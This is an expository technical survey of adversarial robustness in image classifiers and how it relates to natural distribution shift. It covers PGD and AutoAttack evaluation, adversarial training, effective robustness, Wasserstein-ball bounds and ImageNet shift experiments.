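# Adversarial robustness and natural distribution shift: how they are related, and whether robustness carries over between datasets

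## Two kinds of shift and how robustness to each is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually train a neural network on labelled pictures and then test it on held-out pictures from the same source. A network that does well on this test may do worse in two other situations. In one, someone deliberately alters a picture, too slightly for a person to notice, and the network returns a different label. In the other, the pictures come from a different camera, country or website, and accuracy falls even though nobody has altered them.

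Research on adversarial robustness studies the first failure, and research on distribution shift studies the second. Two questions connect them: whether training a network against attacks helps or harms its accuracy when the data change naturally, and whether resistance to attack learned on one dataset carries over to another. The answers depend heavily on what researchers measure, and some results that look contradictory come from measuring different things.

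### Attacks and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition in symbols. A classifier computes a score $g_k$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns the image $x$ to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

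$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The last condition only requires that $z$ still be an image, with all its $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of the attacker's change $\delta = z - x$, and $p$ determines which norm measures that size. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.

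These norms allow very different attacks. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps) produces a perturbation of size 0.031 in $\ell_\infty$, about 1.74 in $\ell_2$ and about 96 in $\ell_1$. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of robustness under shift, evaluates CIFAR-10 models at either 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$. The perturbation above is within the first limit but more than three times the second. Conversely, an attacker limited to 0.5 in $\ell_2$ may change a single number by half its range, which is about sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits. Robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the limit) is therefore meaningful only when the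 norm and $\epsilon$ are known. For ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, *OODRobustBench* uses 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$; other studies use half that.

### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that are under attack during the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

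$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images $x$ with labels $y$, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. The formula refers only to the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so adversarial training affects performance on shifted data only as a side effect.

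Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers usually approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
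3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back, which means that any value now further than $\epsilon$ from the original returns to the edge of its allowed range. Values outside the range of a valid image are clipped too.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

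For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A pixel with value 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts that pixel at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the first step moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and it stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

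Training runs the attack afresh on every batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. With seven attack steps per update, this takes roughly eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. A one-step attack takes less computation, but when Mądry and colleagues trained against one at a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes it produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

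Their CIFAR-10 architecture reaches 95.2% clean accuracy (the share of unattacked images classified correctly) with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reaches 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A loss of clean accuracy this large is typical, and it complicates every later comparison on shifted data, because a model that is worse at classifying ordinary photographs will probably also be worse at classifying unusual ones.

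PGD can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the robust accuracy it yields is only an upper bound. Croce and Hein traced some of the misses to the fixed step size and some to the loss function, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a network is extremely confident, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks (two PGD variants that set their own step sizes, one attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one random search that uses no gradients) and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 out of 49 published deterministic defences by more than ten percentage points, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The drop was much smaller for plain adversarial training, with the model of Mądry and colleagues falling from 47.0% to 44.0%. Results that rely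 on PGD alone should therefore be trusted somewhat less, though the concern is smaller for models from standard adversarial training.

TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, is a variant of adversarial training whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and a second, weighted term that penalises any difference between the network's output on a clean image and its output on the attacked version. The design follows from an identity that is useful well beyond TRADES:

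$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary within the budget. The weight on the second term of the loss lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up for a smaller boundary error.

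### Shifts without an attacker

A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that comes from how people collected the data. A corruption shift is a synthetic change, such as noise, blur or fog, added to existing test images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, classify shifts by whether someone modified the images, so they count both corruptions and adversarial examples as synthetic. An important difference is that only adversarial examples are designed to exploit the network's weaknesses.

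The same few test sets recur throughout this literature.

- ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50, a common network, misclassified them.
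- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, the work of Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- ObjectNet contains crowd-sourced photographs for which, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes, the collectors controlled background, rotation and viewpoint; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
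- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation images under 15 types of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) at five levels of severity each, according to *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of architectures and training methods.
- The CIFAR-10 variants are CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues drew from the larger collection behind CIFAR-10), CIFAR-10.2 (a further reproduction), CINIC (which brings in shrunken ImageNet pictures) and CIFAR10-R (renditions); researchers also apply the 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10 itself.

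ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built it using the same photo site, uploads from a similar period and the same instructions to annotators, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. The ranking of models barely changed, and later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. This is evidence against their initial suspicion that a decade of tuning had overfitted models to the old test images, which would have produced the opposite pattern. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level, so a natural shift can come from how images are selected. Engstrom and colleagues later estimated the drop at less than 3.6 points after correcting for bias in the selection of the new images.

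Comparisons on ImageNet-A need a different caution, because its images were selected using ResNet-50's errors. The paper that introduced the dataset calls them "natural adversarial examples", but no attacker changed them, so here they count as a natural shift. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after a filter removed those ResNet-50 classified correctly, and people then picked 80. An ordinary ResNet-50 therefore scores near zero by construction, which makes it an artificially low baseline for other models. The images are also hard for networks not used in the filtering, such as DenseNet-121, which gets about 2% right, while the paper estimates human accuracy at about 90%.

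Researchers disagree about whether corruptions can stand in for natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. The ImageNet-R paper found that performance on synthetic blur tracked performance on 1,000 real blurry photographs, although none of the methods it tested helped consistently across all the shifts. An average over "distribution shifts" can therefore hide a lot of variation between shifts, especially when most of them are corruptions.

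### Four quantities and two questions

Accuracy can be measured with or without an attack, and on in-distribution data (test data from the same distribution as the training data) or shifted data, which gives four accuracies. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) report all four in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on several domains (data sources) that share a set of classes and tested them on a domain left out of training. The figures below are for PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attack is AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, and the adversarially trained network was trained on equal parts clean and attacked images.

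| Training | Clean accuracy, in-distribution | Robust accuracy, in-distribution | Clean accuracy, unseen domain | Robust accuracy, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 1.6% | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

The column for clean accuracy on the unseen domain shows whether adversarial training helps under shift. On PACS it does not, since the adversarially trained model scores about five points lower than the standard one. The bottom row shows whether robustness survives shift, by comparing the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy on familiar and new data. Much of it survives, falling from 76.0% to 56.7%, whereas the standard model has practically no robust accuracy. "Adversarial robustness generalises" is therefore true of these networks in the sense that robust accuracy carries over to new data, but it does not mean that adversarial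 training improves clean accuracy on an unseen domain such as sketches.

In the bottom row, robust accuracy was 19.3 points lower on the new domain than on the familiar ones. By the identity behind TRADES, this drop is the sum of a 17.5-point fall in clean accuracy and a 1.8-point rise in boundary error (here the gap between clean and robust accuracy), from 16.8 to 18.6. By this measure, the loss of clean accuracy accounts for nearly all of the drop. It slightly understates how much more often the attack succeeded on the new domain, because fewer correctly classified images were left to attack. Of the images that the network classified correctly, 82% withstood the attack on the familiar domains and 75% on the new one. A fall in robust accuracy under shift does not by itself show that attacks have become more effective, because clean accuracy may have fallen too.

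### Effective robustness

Clean accuracy on shifted data is confounded by clean accuracy on ordinary data. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 points for the first.

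Comparing the size of the drops is no cure, because the drop itself changes with accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1 the weakest model that Recht and colleagues list went from 85.6% to 73.1%, a loss of 12.5 points, and the strongest went from 98.4% to 95.5%, a loss of 2.9, without any special measures for robustness. Across models the two accuracies lie close to a straight line. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2 the fitted line is

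$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Effective robustness is the height of a model above such a line. With $\mathrm{acc}_1$ for accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ for accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ for the line fitted to models that had only standard training, Taori and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

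In an invented example, a standard network scores 76% on ImageNet and 64.2% on ImageNetV2, which puts it exactly on the line. With adversarial training, the same network scores 63% on ImageNet and 52% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 49.7% on ImageNetV2 for a model at 63%, so the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +2.3 points. But its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 12.2 points lower than the standard network's. Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness, $\tau = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the model with the intervention and $f$ is its counterpart without it. They say a useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. The distinction matters more for adversarial training than for most methods because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy so much.

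The value of $\rho$ depends on how the line is fitted and on which models define "standard" at a given accuracy. A straight line in raw percentages gives impossible predictions for weak models (the one above predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%), so Taori and colleagues fit theirs after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\ln(a/(1-a))$ and keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. The choice of models matters because Croce and Hein, for example, list an adversarially trained ImageNet model with a clean accuracy of 63.4%. Its neighbours on the line are weak networks such as AlexNet, a 2012 design that scores 56.5%, so rising above them is not much of an achievement for a modern network. Li and colleagues use the same formula with robust accuracy in place of clean accuracy.

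### Three ways of meeting new data

"New data" can mean three things, and they differ in what the model has seen beforehand.

The PACS experiment tested the network on an unseen domain, a data source that has the same classes as the training data but was not used in training. The designers may not use any images from this target domain, even to choose between versions of the model. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and the other test sets listed above are normally used the same way, except that the model has usually trained on one source rather than several.

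Fine-tuning is more lenient because the network also trains on the target data. It first trains on a large dataset, and then some or all of its weights are trained further on labelled examples from the target dataset, which often has different classes. Any robustness it has at the end may come from the first round of training, the second, or both. Earlier studies had found that adversarially trained networks make better starting points for fine-tuning, whereas Alhamoud and colleagues found that such networks were less accurate on unseen domains. They reconcile the two findings by pointing out that the earlier studies let the networks train on the target data.

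Zero-shot use, the third case, involves new classes and no further training. It requires a model that lets the user supply the list of labels at the time of use. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The user writes a short description of each candidate class, and the model picks the one that fits the image best. After adversarially tuning such a model on ImageNet, researchers can test it directly on satellite pictures or flower species. Although the tuning did not include those pictures, the model may well have seen many like them in its original training set of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web.

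## What mathematics guarantees about attacks and distribution shifts

An attacker who slightly alters every image produces a new set of images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on that set. An attack is therefore a kind of distribution shift. Mathematics can describe exactly which shifts robustness to attacks covers, and they include few natural ones. Conclusions about the shifts it doesn't cover require a further assumption, either about the shape of the classifier's decision boundary or about the distance between the old and new data.

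### Attacks as shifts of the whole distribution

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move the images of a distribution $P$ to turn it into another distribution $Q$. A plan for the move, called a coupling $\pi$, pairs images $x$ from $P$ with images $x'$ from $Q$ so that the pairs use up both distributions exactly. With $d(x,x')$ for the distance between two images in the chosen norm, and $s \ge 1$,

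$$W_s(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,d(x,x')^s\Big)^{1/s},\qquad W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\,\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi} d(x,x').$$

$W_1$ is the average length of a move under the cheapest plan. $W_\infty$ is the length of the longest move, ignoring moves of probability zero, under the plan that keeps it shortest. Suppose that $Q$ is a copy of $P$ in which one image in ten has moved by 0.3, and that no other pairing is cheaper. Then $W_1$ is 0.03 and $W_\infty$ is 0.3. (The ∞ in $W_\infty$ is separate from the one in $\ell_\infty$. The norm combines the pixel changes within one image, and $W_\infty$ combines the resulting distances across images.)

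The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $P$ contains every distribution with $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon$. Informally, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains, these are the distributions one can produce by moving each point by at most $\epsilon$. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ does exactly that. Write $P_y$ for the images of class $y$, and let $Q$ have the same share of each class as $P$. Then

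$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\;W_\infty(P_y,Q_y)\le\epsilon\text{ for all }y}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The left side is the adversarial risk, which adversarial training minimises. The right side is the worst ordinary loss over all distributions in the ball, with labels held fixed.

Any $Q$ in the ball comes from moving images by at most $\epsilon$, and no moved image can have a higher loss than the worst point within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the right side cannot exceed the left. Moving every image to its worst point, or arbitrarily close to it, produces a distribution that is also in the ball, so the right side cannot be smaller than the left.

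*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the result for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, extended it after finding that some earlier work had not addressed whether the adversarial risk is well defined. For images, which are points in Euclidean space, they require only that the loss be Lebesgue measurable, which holds for any ordinary neural network.

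The equality implies that if a network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 44%, its clean accuracy is at least 44% on every distribution in the corresponding ball. A measured robust accuracy of 44% does not guarantee this, because it is only an upper bound on the true value.

The same mathematics shows when no classifier can do well. For two equally common classes with image distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, the lowest achievable error under attack is

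$$\tfrac12\big[1-D_\epsilon(P_0,P_1)\big],$$

where $D_\epsilon$ is the smallest share of images that any pairing of the two classes must match at a distance above $2\epsilon$. Imagine images with a single pixel. Half of class 0 has the value 0 and half has 0.50; half of class 1 has 0.55 and half has 1. Without an attacker, perfect classification is easy. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker can move both middle groups to 0.525, where nothing distinguishes them. Only half of the images must be matched at a distance above 0.06, so $D_\epsilon=0.5$ and every classifier has an error of at least 25%.

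Pydi and Jog extended this result to classes of unequal frequency. They also proved that in Euclidean space the lowest possible error under attack equals the lowest possible ordinary error on one pair of shifted classes inside the balls. In principle, adversarial training therefore prepares a classifier for the hardest dataset inside those balls. There is no particular reason to expect a change of camera or website to produce a similar dataset.

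### A budget that holds only on average

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used a different ball, in which the budget limits only the average of $c(x',x)$, a measure of how far an image is moved. This is typically the squared distance, and it is infinite if the label changes. An attacker can therefore leave most images alone and alter a few heavily. This kind of training is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over a set of distributions.

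Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces it to a search around each image:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $W_c$ is the lowest average transport cost of turning $P$ into $Q$, $\rho$ is the upper limit on that average, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving an image. The attacker keeps moving an image as long as the extra loss exceeds the extra penalty. Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$, find the altered image by gradient ascent and then update the weights. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalized loss has a single peak, so gradient ascent reliably finds the worst case. This gives a provable certificate, but only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. For networks built from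 ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, finding the worst case is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother units.

If every image moves by at most $\epsilon$, the average move is also at most $\epsilon$. The average-budget ball of the same radius therefore contains the ∞-Wasserstein ball, and its worst-case risk is at least as high, as *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows. For linear regression, a result in Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, makes it possible to calculate the difference. With squared loss and a $W_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the adversarial risk of a linear model with weights $\theta$ is

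$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2.$$

Suppose a model is right on half of its inputs and off by 2 on the other half, so that its mean squared error is 2, and let $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2=0.5$. If the budget applies to each input separately, the attacker raises the errors to 0.5 and 2.5, for a mean squared error of 3.25. With the $W_2$ budget, the formula gives 3.66, which the attacker achieves by leaving the correctly predicted inputs unchanged and moving the others 1.41 times as far.

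### Why most natural shifts are outside the ball

Suppose a new camera brightens every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring the few pixels that would exceed the maximum. Each image moves by 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. In $\ell_2$, a CIFAR-10 image moves by $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, eleven times the usual budget of 0.5. Pairing the old and new images differently cannot reduce the average distance between them, because the average pixel value of the whole collection has risen by 0.1. The brightened collection therefore exceeds these budgets even if they only have to hold on average.

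Drawings are even further away, because a sketch on white paper differs from a typical photograph in most of its pixels. A change in class frequencies makes the distance infinite when labels are held fixed, even if every new image looks like one from the old source. For example, if cats make up 10% of the old data and 12% of the new, the old data can't be turned into the new without changing some images' labels.

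A network has no guarantee outside the ball, but it may still classify images there correctly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.0% accuracy across five levels of altered brightness, compared with about 95% on clean images, although such networks have almost no resistance to attack. Conversely, a change that is hard to see can greatly reduce accuracy. An ImageNet network they trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on images with severe noise, but only 10% accurate after JPEG compression added artefacts that people can barely notice.

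The radius of the ball is therefore a poor guide to which changes matter to a classifier. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that, for small budgets, the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary risk by roughly $\epsilon$ times the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Training against attacks reduces that gradient near the training images but guarantees nothing about images much further away. In a simple linear model with a spurious feature, such training can even make a natural shift more harmful.

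### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Random noise also moves images far outside the usual $\ell_2$ ball, yet there is a formula that connects it to attacks. It assumes that the decision boundary near an image is flat. Ford and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an image, drawing the change to each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance $r$, the noisy image crosses it with probability $\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

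$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.23. The noise is much longer. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image of $n$ numbers, which is 5.5 for CIFAR-10 and about 39 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. On the larger image, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change only about 1/170 as long as the noise, which causes an error 1% of the time.

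By the same formula, the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ would have to fall to about three in ten million for the nearest error to be at a distance of 0.5.

To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the line expected for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than expected. Several published defences that others had already broken also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so measuring this accuracy can serve as an easy check on claims of robustness.

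One part of the result needs no assumption about the boundary. If a classifier's error rate $\mu$ on noisy images is below $1/2$, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from those images to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary attains this limit, so it is the best case. However, the inequality covers only attacks on images that are already noisy. The result for attacks on clean images still assumes a flat boundary, and that assumption can fail.

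In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. If the boundary between the two labels were flat, that rate would place it 0.246 from the picture. An attack aimed at the poodle label found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to this prediction, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024. About 38% of the noisy copies would cross a flat boundary that close, so the network probably had a narrow or curved region of error that random noise seldom enters. This fits *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), which shows that slices through the boundary near one image can range from nearly flat to highly curved, depending on their direction.

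Adversarial training can break the link between robustness to small attacks and robustness to noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network resisted small attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. The network had apparently learned to push pixel values towards black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

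The formula also does not extend to corruptions unlike Gaussian noise. Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity, from 59.3% to 82.8% under shot noise (the graininess of dim photographs), but lowered it from 90.4% to 72.7% in fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% under reduced contrast. Resistance to small attacks therefore predicts little about accuracy under corruption shifts in general, and the argument does not cover natural shifts.

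### How much robustness a shift can remove

For small shifts within an ∞-Wasserstein ball, robust accuracy on the old data gives a lower bound on robust accuracy on the new data. If each new image is within $\eta$ of an old one with the same label, an attacker who perturbs the new image with budget $\epsilon$ can only reach images within $\epsilon+\eta$ of the old one. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ on the new data is therefore at least robust accuracy at $\epsilon+\eta$ on the old data. For a natural shift as large as the brightening above, $\eta$ alone exceeds any budget at which current networks are usually tested.

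Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a bound that uses average distances instead. They wanted to train networks on synthetic images from a generative model and needed to know how much of the resulting robustness would carry over to real images. Their measure of robustness for a classifier $h$ on a distribution $D$ is

$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\ne y}d(x,x')\Big],$$

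the average distance from an image to the nearest input that $h$ does not assign to the image's true class. An image that is already misclassified contributes zero. The conditional Wasserstein distance between $D$ and a second distribution $\tilde D$ is the $W_1$ distance computed within each class and then averaged over the classes:

$$\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[W_1(D|y,\;\tilde D|y)\big].$$

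If both distributions contain each class in the same proportion, then for every classifier

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)\big|\le\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

The proof pairs each old image with a new image of the same class, minimizing the average distance within pairs, and then applies the triangle inequality. If two paired images are 0.2 apart and the new image is 0.5 from its nearest error, that error is at most 0.7 from the old image. It is also an error for the old image, because the two images have the same label. Averaging over all pairs shows that robustness on the old data exceeds robustness on the new data by at most the average distance within pairs, which is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the same bound in the other direction.

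To test the bound, Sehwag and colleagues built an artificial problem with ten classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, and trained a four-layer convolutional network on it to resist attacks. They then altered the means and covariances of the classes and compared the change in average robustness with the distance between the original and altered distributions. The change stayed below the bound. However, they measured distance with $W_2$, which has an exact formula for normal distributions but is never smaller than the $W_1$ used in the theorem, so the test was easier to pass. The theorem is proven and doesn't need experimental confirmation, and an experiment on Gaussian classes cannot show whether the bound is useful for photographs.

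The theorem is useful only when the conditional Wasserstein distance is smaller than the network's average robustness on the original data. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has an average robustness of 1 in $\ell_2$, twice the usual perturbation budget. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 creates a distance of 5.5, so the new average could be anything from 0 to 6.5, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any robustness remains. If only 5% of the new images are brightened, the distance falls to at most 0.28, and the average must stay between 0.72 and 1.28. Even then, the network could have no robustness on the brightened images, because they contribute little to the average.

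For real image data, the bound appears to be uninformative. The synthetic CIFAR-10 images that Sehwag and colleagues tested were on average 9 to 10 from the nearest real image in pixel space, depending on the generative model. If this is Euclidean distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it is about twenty times their $\ell_2$ budget of 127/255. The underlying distributions may be closer than these finite samples, but that distance is hard to compute. Yet a network trained only on images from the best of these models reached 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images. Robustness can evidently carry over even when the bound is uninformative, although common image-similarity scores do not predict how much.

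No bound that depends only on the conditional Wasserstein distance can be tighter for every classifier and every shift. Sehwag and colleagues prove this by moving each image part of the way towards its nearest error, which reduces average robustness by exactly that distance. A natural shift is unlikely to move every image towards its nearest error, but a tighter bound would need assumptions about the shift or the training method. They leave open whether some training method achieves a much smaller loss of robustness. A different distance $d$ that treats a brightened picture as nearly unchanged would make the bound smaller, but the theorem would then cover attacks measured by that distance instead of the usual pixel attacks.

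More recent work has refined the theory of attacks inside the ∞-Wasserstein ball. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) restates the equality between adversarial risk and the worst case over the ball as part of a general theory of worst-case problems. Training minimizes a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate itself provides no useful gradient, but a low substitute loss under attack does not guarantee a low error rate under attack. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the worst-case distributions in the ball to derive bounds that relate the two. Such bounds can make the guarantee for small attacks more precise, but they do not extend it to shifts outside the ball.

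## Whether robustness to attacks improves accuracy on natural shifts, and the reverse

The theory doesn't cover most natural shifts, so only experiments can show whether adversarial training helps with them. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks are about as accurate on new photographs as their clean accuracy predicts, but far more accurate than it predicts on drawings and paintings. Because their clean accuracy is low, they tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks on new photographs. The evidence on whether robustness to natural shifts helps against attacks is more one-sided, since networks that are robust to corruptions can have almost no resistance to attack.

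### Two hundred models on new photographs

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline for each shift to the 78 models with standard training, from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNet. Where a test set covers fewer classes than ImageNet, they computed ImageNet accuracy on only those classes. The line explains practically all the variation among standard models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). The fit is looser on YTBB-Robust (0.83), a set of video frames whose categories don't match ImageNet's well.

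On ImageNetV2, adversarially trained models stay close to this line. A ResNet-50 trained against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 scores 62.4% on ImageNet and has an effective robustness (accuracy above the line) of +0.5 points. With a budget of 8/255, the figures are 47.9% and +1.4. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.1% and lies 0.8 points below the line. Adversarial training therefore improves effective robustness slightly, but it lowers clean accuracy, and ImageNetV2 accuracy falls steeply as clean accuracy falls. Using the slope that Recht and colleagues fitted, the 4/255 model is roughly 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than the ordinary one.

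The results on video are more favourable. Taori and colleagues took one frame of a clip together with up to 20 similar-looking neighbours, and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Of all the natural shifts they tested, this one is most like an attack, because the changes look small and the worst one determines the score. Adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points higher on one video dataset and 4.9 points higher on the other than predicted from their accuracy on the single frames. Even so, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate, respectively, than the ordinary ResNet-50.

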